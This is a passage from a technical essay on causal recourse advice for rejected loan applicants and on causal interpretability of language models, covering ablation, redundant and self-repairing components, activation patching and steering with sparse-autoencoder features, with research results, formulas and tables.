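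Karimi and colleagues compared counterfactual and causal advice for 50 rejected applicants in the German credit data. They measured the size of each change relative to the range of that feature in the data. Counterfactual advice required 39% more change on average when the lender used logistic regression and 65% more when it used a decision tree. For example, a 32-year-old man asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The counterfactual advice was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to reapply in a year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months.

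The direction of this result was certain in advance, because the researchers' method looks for the lowest-effort action that works in the causal model, and counterfactual advice can at best tie with it. The sizes of the differences depend on how effort is measured and on causal equations that the researchers estimated by linear regression. Nobody checked whether borrowing $800 less shortens a loan by two months.

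### Equations that data cannot settle

The advice to earn $85,000 depends on the 0.3 and on $U$ staying the same. Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that a lender generally cannot work out such equations from data, however much it has. Without the true structural equations, nobody can guarantee the result of an action that affects other features.

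The proof uses two causal models, A and B. In both, each applicant has a hidden number $U$, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $K$. In the applicant's present situation, both models set one of her features to 0 if $U$ is 0, and to 1 otherwise. If she acts, model A sets that feature to $U$ and model B sets it to $K - U$.

Since $U$ is evenly spread, so is $K - U$. The models therefore predict the same data, even from a randomised experiment in which researchers make some people act and leave others alone. But an applicant whose feature is now 0 must have $U = 0$, so acting would leave her at 0 under model A and take her to $K$ under model B. If the lender approves only high values, the advice fails under model A and works under model B. Records of the same people before and after they act could distinguish the models, but only if we assume that their hidden circumstances stayed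 the same in between.

Karimi and colleagues therefore aim for a high probability of success and offer two ways to get it. One assumes that each feature is an unknown function of its causes plus random noise with a bell-shaped distribution. A statistical technique called a Gaussian process averages over the possible functions, giving more weight to those that fit the data, and produces a range of possible results for this applicant. The method then picks the cheapest action for which

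$$\mathbb{E}[h] \ge 0.5 + \gamma\sqrt{\text{Var}[h]},$$

where $h$ is the lender's score after the action and 0.5 is the pass mark. A larger $\gamma$ gives a bigger safety margin.

The other way uses only the graph of which features affect which, without assuming anything about the equations. It estimates the action's average effect among people who match the applicant on every feature the action cannot affect. For a raise, the matched features might include age and education but not savings. This estimate suits cases where the hidden influences change between applications, while the individual estimate makes more sense if they are lasting facts about her.

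They tested both on a simulated lender with seven variables, including income, savings and loan amount. Because they had written the true equations, they could check whether each recommendation led to approval. The table shows how often the recommendations did for three types of lending model. The last column gives the average size of the recommended change for logistic regression, as a percentage of the features' ranges.

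| How the method predicts the effect of an action | Logistic regression | Neural network | Random forest | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True equations, for comparison | 100% | 100% | 100% | 15.8 |
| Best-fitting linear equations | 19% | 80% | 94% | 15.4 |
| Best-fitting curved equations | 41% | 87% | 92% | 15.6 |
| Gaussian process average | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18.0 |
| Average effect in a similar group | 94% | 95% | 100% | 23.7 |

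The 19% is alarming, although the same linear equations did well with a random forest. A likely reason for the failures is that the smallest successful change takes the applicant exactly to the pass mark, so a small error in her predicted savings can get her rejected again. A safety margin fixes this, but she then has to make a change about 14% larger, or 50% larger with the group average. However, all of these methods had the correct causal graph, and the simulation had no hidden common causes.

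### Approval without improvement

Even if the applicant correctly predicts every side effect and gets her loan, she may be no more likely to repay it. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, turned the distinction between gaming and improvement into a formula. For a decision rule $f$ and a true outcome $Y$, such as repayment, they define

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}[Y \text{ after people respond to } f] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

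If $I(f)$ is positive, the rule encourages improvement. Otherwise it encourages gaming.

One example is a company that screens software engineers partly by their contributions to open-source projects. Contributing may make people better engineers, or better engineers may contribute more. Either would produce the same correlation in the company's records, but telling applicants to contribute more would make them better at the job only in the first case.

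Miller and colleagues show that a rule based on a symptom doesn't always encourage gaming. Suppose that training improves skill, skill leads to more contributions, and the company looks only at contributions. If training makes contributing much easier, the easiest way to contribute more includes some training, so skill rises as well. The result depends on how hard each action is as well as on what causes what.

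They also proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out the causal graph. For example, when people can change only one feature, a rule can encourage improvement only if that feature affects the true outcome. Anyone who can design such rules can therefore also find the causes.

The improvement-focused recourse of König and colleagues leaves the decision rule alone and changes the advice. It picks the cheapest action $a$ for which

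$$P(Y = 1 \text{ afterwards} \mid do(a), x) \ge \gamma,$$

where $x$ is the person's current features and $\gamma$ is now the chosen probability of real improvement. Approval should follow if the lender's scores remain accurate on average after people act. In that case the average score is at least $\gamma$. Write $t$ for the pass mark and $\eta$ for the share who get approved. Nobody who passes can score above 1 and nobody who fails can score above $t$, so $\gamma \le \eta + (1-\eta)t$, and therefore

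$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}.$$

With a 95% chance of improvement and a pass mark of 0.5, at least 90% get approved.

König and colleagues ran four simulations to compare this advice with counterfactual explanations and with causal recourse, Karimi and colleagues' method, which is designed only to get approval. In one, a company judges programmers partly by their activity on GitHub, a website for sharing code. Another is a more detailed version of the hospital example, in which visitors are screened for Covid. The table gives results for a target of 90%, using the versions of causal and improvement-focused recourse that are given the full equations. "Other models" are models trained on the same data with similar accuracy.

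| Simulation | Advice | Really improved | Approved | Approved by other models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programmers | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 70% | 0.10 |
| Programmers | Improvement-focused | 96% | 96% | 96% | 10.38 |
| Covid | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.55 |
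| Covid | Improvement-focused | 89% | 89% | 89% | 1.61 |

In the programmer simulation, the approval-seeking methods recommended polishing GitHub profiles, for instance by adding more commits (saved changes to code). Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or work experience, which took about a hundred times as much effort as following causal recourse. The researchers chose the effort values, but a degree clearly takes more effort than a few commits.

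König and colleagues argue that improvement is better for applicants too, because its benefits last when the model changes. That holds for the programmers, but in the Covid simulation, gaming took about a third as much effort as improvement and got everyone into the hospital, even under the other models. A visitor who only wants to get in would have no reason to prefer the improvement-focused advice unless the hospital retrained its model on people who had gamed it.

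Sticking to real causes does not guarantee much improvement either. In a simulation where every feature was a cause of the outcome, causal recourse improved only 47% of people. It moved people just past a pass mark of 0.5, where a person has about an even chance of a good outcome.

### Advice that expires

König and colleagues worked out what retraining would do in a simpler version of the hospital example. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of the vaccinated visitors, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the others. Symptoms match the true condition 95% of the time. A model trained on 2,000 visitors admits everyone without symptoms. Causal recourse recommends that the rest suppress their symptoms with cough drops, which is easier than getting vaccinated. Only 5% of these people are free of Covid, so once they have all followed the advice and been admitted, the model is right about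 5% of them instead of 95%.

The hospital then retrains the model on equal numbers of original visitors and people who followed the advice. The new model turns away all unvaccinated people, with or without symptoms. Taking cough drops now gets people in only if they were already vaccinated, which is true of about 13% of those the first model turned away.

König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied when advice survives this kind of retraining. ("Performative" is the term for predictions or advice that change the data they are about.) Let $\hat{L}(x)$ be 1 if the original model approves someone with features $x$ and 0 if it doesn't. Let $\hat{L}^m(x)$ be the decision of the best possible model trained on a mixture of original applicants and people who followed the advice, with the same pass mark. The advice is performatively valid for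 a set of applicants if

$$\hat{L}^m(x) \ge \hat{L}(x)$$

for all of their features $x$, whatever the proportions of the mixture. In other words, the new model must approve everyone in the set whom the old one would have approved.

König and colleagues proved that this holds if, once the lender knows a person's new features, learning whether she acted on advice would not help predict whether she is qualified. Assuming no hidden common causes, this condition can fail only if people changed an effect of what is being predicted, such as a cough when predicting an illness, or if such an effect influenced who got which advice.

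Because of the second problem, even advice to change a real cause can fail. In one of their examples, half of a company's job applicants have a degree. Applicants' autonomy is spread evenly from 0 to 1, but the company cannot see it. Applicants with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and those without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but applicants without one are active only if they are qualified.

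The company approves anyone with at least a 50% chance of being qualified. That includes everyone with a degree, since 55% of them are qualified. It rejects only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity, all of whom have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. Suppose they all follow advice to get a degree. Only those with autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified, which is 0.10/0.55, or 18%. On paper they look exactly like the earlier graduates. If they make up 20% of the new training data, the share of qualified people among active graduates is

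$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.55 + 0.2 \times 0.18}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2} \approx 0.43.$$

The retrained model rejects all of them, including those who had a degree from the start.

A method that relies on group averages can easily give this advice, because 55% of people in general would be qualified if they got a degree. That average includes many people the company would never have rejected. The same thing happened in the more detailed Covid simulation, where the group version of improvement-focused recourse had a target of 90% improvement but achieved 81%.

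The company could avoid the problem by leaving GitHub activity out of its model, but its predictions might become much less accurate. If the company keeps it in, advice to change only causes stays valid under either of two conditions that König and colleagues identify. In the first, the hidden influences are drawn again at random before the person reapplies. Their example is a patient in a closed psychiatric facility who asks to spend a day outside, where the hidden influences include the weather and the choice of questions in a quick examination. In the second, the hidden influences stay the same, and the old and new features reveal the same information about them. This happens, for example, when the hidden influences simply add to the effects of the other variables.

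Advice to change an effect can still fail under either condition. If patients learn to give better answers in the examination, the examination predicts their risk less well. The retrained model then relies more on their general risk score, so patients with a bad score have to stay inside after all.

In experiments with five kinds of simulated equations and one model fitted to real college data, the researchers retrained on data in which a third of the people had acted on advice. With the college data, the approval rate among those who had followed counterfactual explanations or causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. The approval rate for people who followed improvement-focused recourse did not fall in any of the six settings, including some where neither condition held. The researchers deliberately made effects easier to change than causes, so the other two methods always recommended changing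 effects. The fall therefore shows how badly such advice can fail, and a lender whose applicants find it easier to change causes might see a much smaller one.

### Retraining until the rule settles

A lender that retrains once will probably retrain again. Avasarala and colleagues model the whole cycle, in which a lender adopts a scoring rule, applicants act on its advice and the lender retrains. The score is a sum of the features weighted by $w$. Each arrow in the causal graph has a number, and adding up the contributions along every path gives an action's total effect. In the savings example, a one-dollar raise increases salary by 1 and savings by 0.3. The matrix $G_x$ contains the total effects of actions on the features, and a similar matrix contains their effects on the true outcome.

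Each applicant gets the action that raises her score the most after subtracting its cost. If costs grow with the square of the change, that action is

$$a^* = \frac{\kappa}{2}\, C^{-1} G_x w,$$

where $C$ contains the costs and $\kappa$ measures how strongly people respond. The applicant's own features do not appear in the formula, so everyone gets the same advice. This keeps the mathematics manageable, but it is a long way from advice tailored to one person.

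A rule is stable if retraining on the people who responded to it produces the same rule again. Following advice based on a stable rule therefore does not make the advice out of date. Avasarala and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a stable rule if $\kappa$ is small enough, and it must be smaller when actions are easier and causal effects are stronger. On both of their datasets, the proof covers only values of $\kappa$ below about 0.00000001, far lower than any realistic response.

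In practice, retraining often settled well beyond that limit. On records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, it settled within a few rounds for every $\kappa$ tested. On simulated loan data, it settled for small values of $\kappa$ but not for 5, 10 or 15. Adjusting the weights slightly in each round, instead of retraining fully, moved steadily towards a stable rule on both datasets. The stable rules also predicted outcomes better than a rule that ignored people's responses, and their advantage grew with $\kappa$.

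However, the researchers simulated the responses, and no borrower in Taiwan changed anything. The outcomes were probabilities from a model fitted to the original records. Their main comparison is about prediction error, which matters to the lender but doesn't show how many applicants became better able to repay.

### What partial causal knowledge is worth

One objection is that lenders rarely know the causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept this but reply that it applies to anyone who recommends actions. Using a counterfactual explanation as advice also assumes a causal model, usually a false one, in which no feature affects any other. This is a good reply to people who think they can avoid causal assumptions, but it doesn't help a lender find the right ones.

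A lender can give better advice without knowing all the equations. If it knows only that savings don't fall when salaries rise, it can tell the applicant that a salary of $100,000 will be enough and that she may need less. If it also knows that people save at most 30% of a raise, it can tell her that the salary she needs is between $85,000 and $100,000.

If the lender knows only part of the causal graph, Karimi and colleagues suggest that it recommend only actions whose effects it can work out from its data, or that it calculate upper and lower bounds on the effects.

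Even without any numbers, a lender that sorts features into causes and effects of repayment can stop recommending changes to the effects. According to König and colleagues, if an action changes only causes and guarantees a group an average score of at least 0.5, members of that group have, on average, at least a 50% chance of real improvement. This again assumes no hidden common causes and an accurate model.

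A lender without causal knowledge can also protect applicants from retraining by promising to honour its advice until a stated date. König and colleagues point out that if the advice only helps applicants game the model, this promise commits the lender to decisions it knows are wrong. Making such a promise therefore gives the lender a financial reason to find out which of the model's features causally affect repayment.

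## How changing a model differs from advising an applicant

The engineer whose language model gives wrong refund advice can run a prompt, suppress a component, run the same prompt again and compare the two answers. He can then undo the change and try another. The loan applicant can't take a better-paid job in another city, see what happens to her savings, and then go back and try something else from the same starting point.

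*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) describes causal analysis of neural networks as almost the opposite of causal analysis elsewhere. Researchers know the whole causal model, including every weight, and they can set any activation and read all the others. The analysis is difficult because the network has an enormous number of parts, most of which have no obvious meaning.

Karimi and colleagues found that lenders face an obstacle because they can't see an applicant's hidden circumstances. An engineer changing a language model doesn't face this obstacle, because the model has no hidden circumstances. If he repeats the prompt and fixes the random numbers that the model uses to pick words, the second run differs from the first only because of what he changed.

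The applicant also has to worry about whether the lender's model matches the world. *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that changing a model's input reveals a direct cause of the real outcome only under strict conditions. For example, the model must have learned the true probabilities exactly, and none of its inputs can be an effect of the outcome. The engineer doesn't need these conditions to predict his model's output, because he is changing the model itself.

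An engineer who knows every equation in a network largely has a causal model of it, but he still doesn't know what a change will do until he runs it, and an attribution may predict the result poorly. Other components may compensate for the one he removes, or his intervention may create activations that the model never produces by itself. A change that works on his test prompts may also fail with customers or after further training.

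### Two components that can each do the job

Suppose a small network has two components, A and B, and each writes a 1 when a customer asks about refunds. Call their outputs $a$ and $b$. A later part of the network computes

$$y = \max(0,\, a + b) - \max(0,\, a + b - 1),$$

and the model gives the wrong refund advice when $y = 1$. With both components working, $y = 2 - 1 = 1$. If the engineer ablates A, then $y = 1 - 0 = 1$, and the same happens if he ablates only B. If he ablates both, $y = 0$ and the wrong advice stops.

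Single ablations therefore score A and B at zero, the same as a component C whose output nothing uses. Gradients don't help either, because a small change in $a$ moves both terms equally and the changes cancel. Shapley values give A and B ½ each, since whichever comes first in the ordering gets all the credit. This divides the total fairly, but removing either component alone leaves the output unchanged.

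In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove that scores measured one component at a time in the intact model can't always distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant part. To solve this, they remove the main components first and then measure the others again. In the toy network, once A is gone, ablating B takes $y$ from 1 to 0, while ablating C still doesn't change $y$.

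A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour stops without it. It is sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without the other candidates, given the rest of the network. A and B are each sufficient but not necessary. If the later part of the network required a 1 from both, each would be necessary but not sufficient.

Engineers can test whether a component is necessary or sufficient with activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that the direction of copying matters. Copying A's activation from a run on a delivery question into a run on a refund question tests whether A is necessary ("noising"). Copying it the other way tests whether A is sufficient ("denoising"). In the toy network, the wrong advice remains when either component is noised alone,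 and returns when either is denoised.

One component can be enough to produce a behaviour, but an engineer who wants to stop it has to block every route that could produce it. A test showing that A can cause the wrong advice therefore doesn't show that removing A will end it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give this as an example of a wider problem in which researchers show that a component is sufficient and then call it "the" mechanism. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence.

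Most automatic methods for finding the components behind a behaviour use noising. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) show that these methods cannot find all the members of an either-or group, and that gradient-based versions find none. They also found that in real language models these groups typically connect backup paths for the same function.

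The toy network is tidier than anything researchers have found. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, noted that nobody had yet shown that a large language model has components that are fully redundant while all are active. Usually each component adds something measurable. There was already good evidence, though, of backup components, which do little until another component fails.

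### Evidence of self-repair

The attention part of each layer consists of several parallel heads. The best-studied backups are heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Researchers give the model a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". Three heads do most of the copying of that name to the output. The model's logit (its raw score for a word, before conversion to a probability) is 2.57 higher for the right name than for the wrong one. Gong and colleagues report that ablating all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Ablating the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual ablations' effects.

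McGrath and colleagues found the same thing in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on a different prompt. A later attention layer often increased its contribution, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the leading answer's logit, also reduced it less. When the replaced layer was in the middle of the network, these responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. One early theory was that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, caused this compensation, but DeepMind had trained this model without it.

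In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) studied self-repair on ordinary training text instead of narrow tasks, and removed single attention heads instead of whole layers. They found self-repair in several model families, but it was incomplete and erratic. When the same head was removed, the rest of the model might reverse most of the drop in the correct word's score in one case and little of it in the next. Sometimes it overcompensated, and the correct word scored higher than before the removal.

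Perhaps 30% of the repair came from rescaling rather than from another component taking over. Before computing its output, the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left.

Another part comes from components that were already offsetting the one removed. Suppose an early component adds $x$ to a word's logit and a later one, responding to it, subtracts $0.7x$. An attribution based on each component's output assigns $x$ to the early one. If the engineer ablates the early component, the later one no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$.

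Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does, and that it is this kind of counterweight. They studied four models judging whether statements were true or false. In each, they found one or two neurons carrying about half of the verdict, and turned that signal down in steps instead of deleting it. Write $\lambda$ for the signal's strength, with 1 for its normal value, 0 for no information and −1 for the value it would have if the statement had the opposite truth value. The contribution of a later component $r$ to the verdict was then roughly

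$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope $\gamma_r$ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative, meaning the component opposed the signal. Lines fitted at three strengths predicted the response at two new ones to within about 9% of its range. If this holds generally, an engineer could measure this opposition before removing anything. So far the evidence comes from a task with a one-word answer and from the name-copying task in GPT-2 small, where seven of the ten heads that could be tested followed the same rule.

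The amount of repair also depends on the size of the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) did the same 0.5 logits of damage to name-copying heads in six Pythia models, a family trained on the same data in the same order. In the smallest model (410 million parameters), the rest of the network restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than was lost. In the largest (12 billion), about 0.38 logits of the damage remained. An engineer who tests an ablation on a small model could see no harm, yet find that most of the damage persists in a larger one.

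Large models still compensate. When Gupta and colleagues stopped the responding heads in the largest model from adjusting, the harm rose by about 0.30 logits. Even 12 billion parameters is small by current standards, and they tested only one task with templated sentences, so the trend may not continue.

### Activations the model never produces

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 when a statement is true and 3 when it is false. The midpoint, 4, favours neither answer. Setting the neuron to zero, the simplest kind of ablation, doesn't remove its information, because zero is four times as far from the midpoint as the activation for a false statement. This may push the model strongly towards "false".

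Ahmad and colleagues make this point about ablation in general. Zeroing an activation, replacing it with its average and copying it from another prompt all amount to setting $\lambda$ to some value, but the data determine that value, and it differs from prompt to prompt. Averages can also be unnatural. Mueller mentions two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their average is the centre, which they never reach. Copying activations from a similar prompt usually keeps the model closer to normal, which is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer it.

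If the engineer plans to ablate a component permanently, the unnatural activation is part of the correction, and a test run correctly measures its effect on the tested prompt. The activation becomes a problem when he uses the result to infer what the component normally does, or expects the same result on prompts he hasn't tried. Rushing and Nanda warn that models may respond erratically to such activations because training doesn't prepare models for them.

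### Where the analogy holds

The table pairs the failures of advice to applicants with their counterparts in a language model.

| Failure in recourse | Counterpart in a model | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Unresponsive feature | Removing a component that contributed leaves the answer unchanged | Weak |
| Need for joint change | Redundant components must be removed together | Close |
| Downstream effect, such as a raise that changes savings | Later components respond to the change | Close, but the engineer can measure it |
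| Gaming | The change corrects the test prompts but not the answers customers get | Partial |
| Expiry after retraining | The change stops working after further training | Weak |

The first pairing is weak because the obstacles differ. The 65-year-old applicant with low savings was like the toy network, since either her age or her savings was enough for a denial. She couldn't avoid the denial because she couldn't change her age, whereas the engineer can ablate both components once he knows about them.

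Gaming is a better match, but an applicant's ability to repay is separate from the lender's prediction and may take years to observe. By contrast, the answers customers get are outputs of the same model on other prompts, so the engineer can learn a lot by testing more prompts. But he has to test the right kind of output. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that many studies of models' internal mechanisms examine only the next token, while real use involves long answers. A component that determines the first word of a refund answer may have little influence on the advice three sentences later.

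The advice to applicants expired because so many people followed it that the lender's retrained model rejected them. A company usually retrains a language model for reasons unrelated to the engineer's change, and the change fails because the components have moved or now serve other functions. Mueller notes, for example, that sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations in terms of a large dictionary of features, may not carry over to a model after substantial further training. The two cases would be more similar if the company kept training the model until it passed the engineer's test.

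### Matched random controls

Suppose the engineer suppresses the top-ranked component, and 30 of 100 wrong refund answers become right. Many of those corrections might have happened whichever component he suppressed, because any large disturbance can shift a model away from a wrong answer. To check, he needs a matched random control, which is the same intervention, at the same strength, on a randomly chosen target. If suppressing random targets corrects 28 answers on average, the attribution has contributed very little.

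The matching matters because most components do little on any given prompt, so almost any active component would beat an unmatched random one. He also needs at least 19 random targets. A chosen component that was no better than a random one would still beat all $n$ targets with probability $1/(n+1)$, which falls to 5% at $n = 19$.

Gong and colleagues used a demanding version of this control. They ranked the heads in GPT-2 small by how much more each one mattered after the three main name-copying heads were removed. A known backup head ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model. To check that this didn't come from damage in general, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads and kept the 16 that best matched the real set in harm to the task, size of the change in the output and depth in the network. When they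 removed those sets instead, the figure was about 40%, no better than chance.

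## Steering a language model with interpretable features

A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it awkward to correct the model by changing that neuron. Many researchers prefer to work with the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which usually have labels in plain English. Suppose the engineer finds a feature labelled "refund policies" that is active whenever a customer asks about refunds. His software lets him turn it up or down, but he can't tell from the label what will happen if he does. The model might give better refund advice, start mentioning refunds in answers about delivery, or behave as before.

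### From activations to features and back

An SAE is a small network, separate from the language model, that rewrites the model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, write its two steps, encoding and decoding, as

$$a = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,a + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

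Here $x$ is the residual stream at one token, and $a$ contains one activation for each feature. The function $\sigma$ sets low values to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the residual stream, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation and adds the results to get $\hat{x}$, an approximation of $x$.

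Much of the research uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, with dictionaries of about 16,000 features or more. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the quantity that training minimises:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \times (\text{number of active features}).$$

The squared error penalises an inaccurate copy, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for using many features. Nobody decides in advance what the features should mean. To label a feature, researchers usually run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where the feature was most active, and have another language model describe what those passages have in common.

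To steer with feature $i$, Arad and colleagues increase its activation before decoding:

$$\tilde{a}_i = a_i + s\,a_{\max},$$

where $s$ is the steering strength and $a_{\max}$ is the highest activation of any feature at that point. Because the decoder only adds up directions, the result is the old copy plus $s\,a_{\max}$ times the direction of feature $i$. Jørgensen and Hansen set the activation to a fixed value instead. They also add back whatever part of $x$ the SAE failed to copy, so that the feature they are steering is the only thing that changes.

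Steering pushes the residual stream along the feature's decoder direction. The feature's label, however, depends on the encoder, which determines when the feature is active. The training objective links the encoder and decoder only through how accurately they reconstruct $x$, and it doesn't measure what later layers do with the decoder direction. The label therefore comes from observing the feature, not from intervening on it as steering does.

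One response is to change the training, as Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) do in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*. They train each layer's features to predict the next layer's, and the last layer's features to reproduce the model's output. But most evidence about steering comes from SAEs trained only to reproduce activations.

### Steering a feature labelled "AI self-disclaimer"

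In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) found a misleading label for a feature in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. The text that most activated the feature contained disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons with humans. When they asked the model questions such as what fascinated it, 97% of its normal answers included a disclaimer. Subtracting the feature's direction lowered this to 61%, much as the label would suggest. The text stayed about as varied as normal, but the model now called itself "we" in every answer, compared with 6% before, which nobody could have predicted from the label.

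In a 1.7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen family, amplifying a similarly labeled self-disclaimer feature reduced disclaimers instead of increasing them. The share of answers with disclaimers fell from 87.5% to 34.4% at medium strength and to zero at high strength, and the model began to produce text about contemplation and self-examination.

Much of this musing was repetitive. The usual automatic checks, which look for very short answers and for the same word many times in a row, found nothing wrong at medium strength. But only 12 of the 96 answers passed a stricter test for repeated phrases and a narrow vocabulary, compared with 89 of 96 without steering.

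Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried the 50 highest-ranked Qwen features and found no other case of steering switching the model to a different but coherent style. Such switches may be rare, or the text may usually become incoherent before steering is strong enough to cause one.

They also found that features can back each other up, like the attention heads in GPT-2 small. Suppressing any one of three Qwen features (about philosophy, self-disclaimers and wonder) left recipes and instructions for changing a tyre intact. When the researchers suppressed all three at the same setting, 7 of 72 answers kept their format but had meaningless codes in place of content. The same failure occurred in 6 of 2,400 answers when they disturbed the residual stream by the same amount in random directions, and in none of 360 when they suppressed five other sets of three features. Suppressing those other sets often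 damaged the text in different ways, so this control shows only that the kind of damage depends on which features are suppressed.

### Input features and output features

Arad and colleagues gave each feature two scores to predict whether it would be good for steering. Both scores use a list $\ell$ of the 20 tokens that rank highest under the logit lens, which applies the model's final step directly to the feature's direction and skips all the layers in between.

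The input score measures whether the feature responds to those same tokens. For each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, the researchers find the token on which it is most active. If $T$ is the set of these tokens, the input score is the fraction of them that are in $\ell$:

$$S_{\text{in}} = \frac{|\{t \in T : t \in \ell\}|}{|T|}.$$

The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model produce those tokens. The researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and steer with a strength of 10. They then find the token in $\ell$ that the model ranks highest as its next token. If $r$ is this token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the number of tokens in the model's vocabulary, they calculate

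$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}.$$

A token with a substantial probability must rank near the top of a very large vocabulary, so the bracketed term is close to 1. On a neutral prompt, $P_{\text{unsteered}}$ is close to 0. The output score is therefore roughly the probability that the steered model outputs the feature's best token next.

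A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 responds to the word "primary". Its input score is 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Given the prompt "She saw a", the model wrote about a teacher with moderate steering and repeated "school" over and over with strong steering. Amplifying the feature made the model continue as though the previous word had been "primary", rather than making it write about that word.

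A feature in layer 22 has the opposite scores, 0 for input and 0.81 for output, and its top five tokens are all forms of the word "hair". Steering with this feature at the right strength made the model write about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, while steering too strongly made it repeat "hair".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from each layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. In the first half of each network, input scores were typically high and output scores close to zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores tended to be low in the layers between. Even features with two high scores could steer badly. For example, amplifying one whose top token was "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

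Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of words from $\ell$ in each short text from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random didn't help. Choosing late layers raised the average only to about 0.8, so the score added something beyond depth. However, this test is partly circular, because it counts the same 20 tokens that the output score uses. A better test would use a separate judge of whether the steering worked.

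### The AxBench results

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, provides such a judge. The steered model gets an ordinary instruction and has to follow it while bringing in a given concept. Another language model rates the answer 0, 1 or 2 for the concept, for fluency and for following the instruction. If the ratings are $c$, $f$ and $r$, the overall score is

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/f + 1/r},$$

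or zero if any rating is zero.

In one of Jørgensen and Hansen's examples, a model with a feature for alcohol turned up correctly translated "good evening" into French, then added a warning about drinking too much. The answer got 1 for fluency and 2 for the other two criteria, so its overall score was 3/(1 + ½ + ½) = 1.5. With a feature for China turned up, the model gave a guide to Beijing when asked what to see in Montgomery, Alabama. That answer got full marks for the concept but zero overall. The judge also makes mistakes. It gave zero for the concept of ornithology to a biography that described Walt Disney as a "mousey-looking bird".

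Arad and colleagues compared their filtered SAE features with the original AxBench results at two layers of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT (learns how to change activations) | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns one direction) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA (trains small additions to the weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
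| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE without a filter, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE as first reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |

At layer 20, SAE steering scored 0.191 as first reported and 0.546 after filtering, while prompting scored 1.075. The filter doesn't account for the whole increase, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 without it. They suggest that they may have drawn a different set of instructions than Wu and colleagues did, or that the judge may be inconsistent. At layer 31, the filter raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470.

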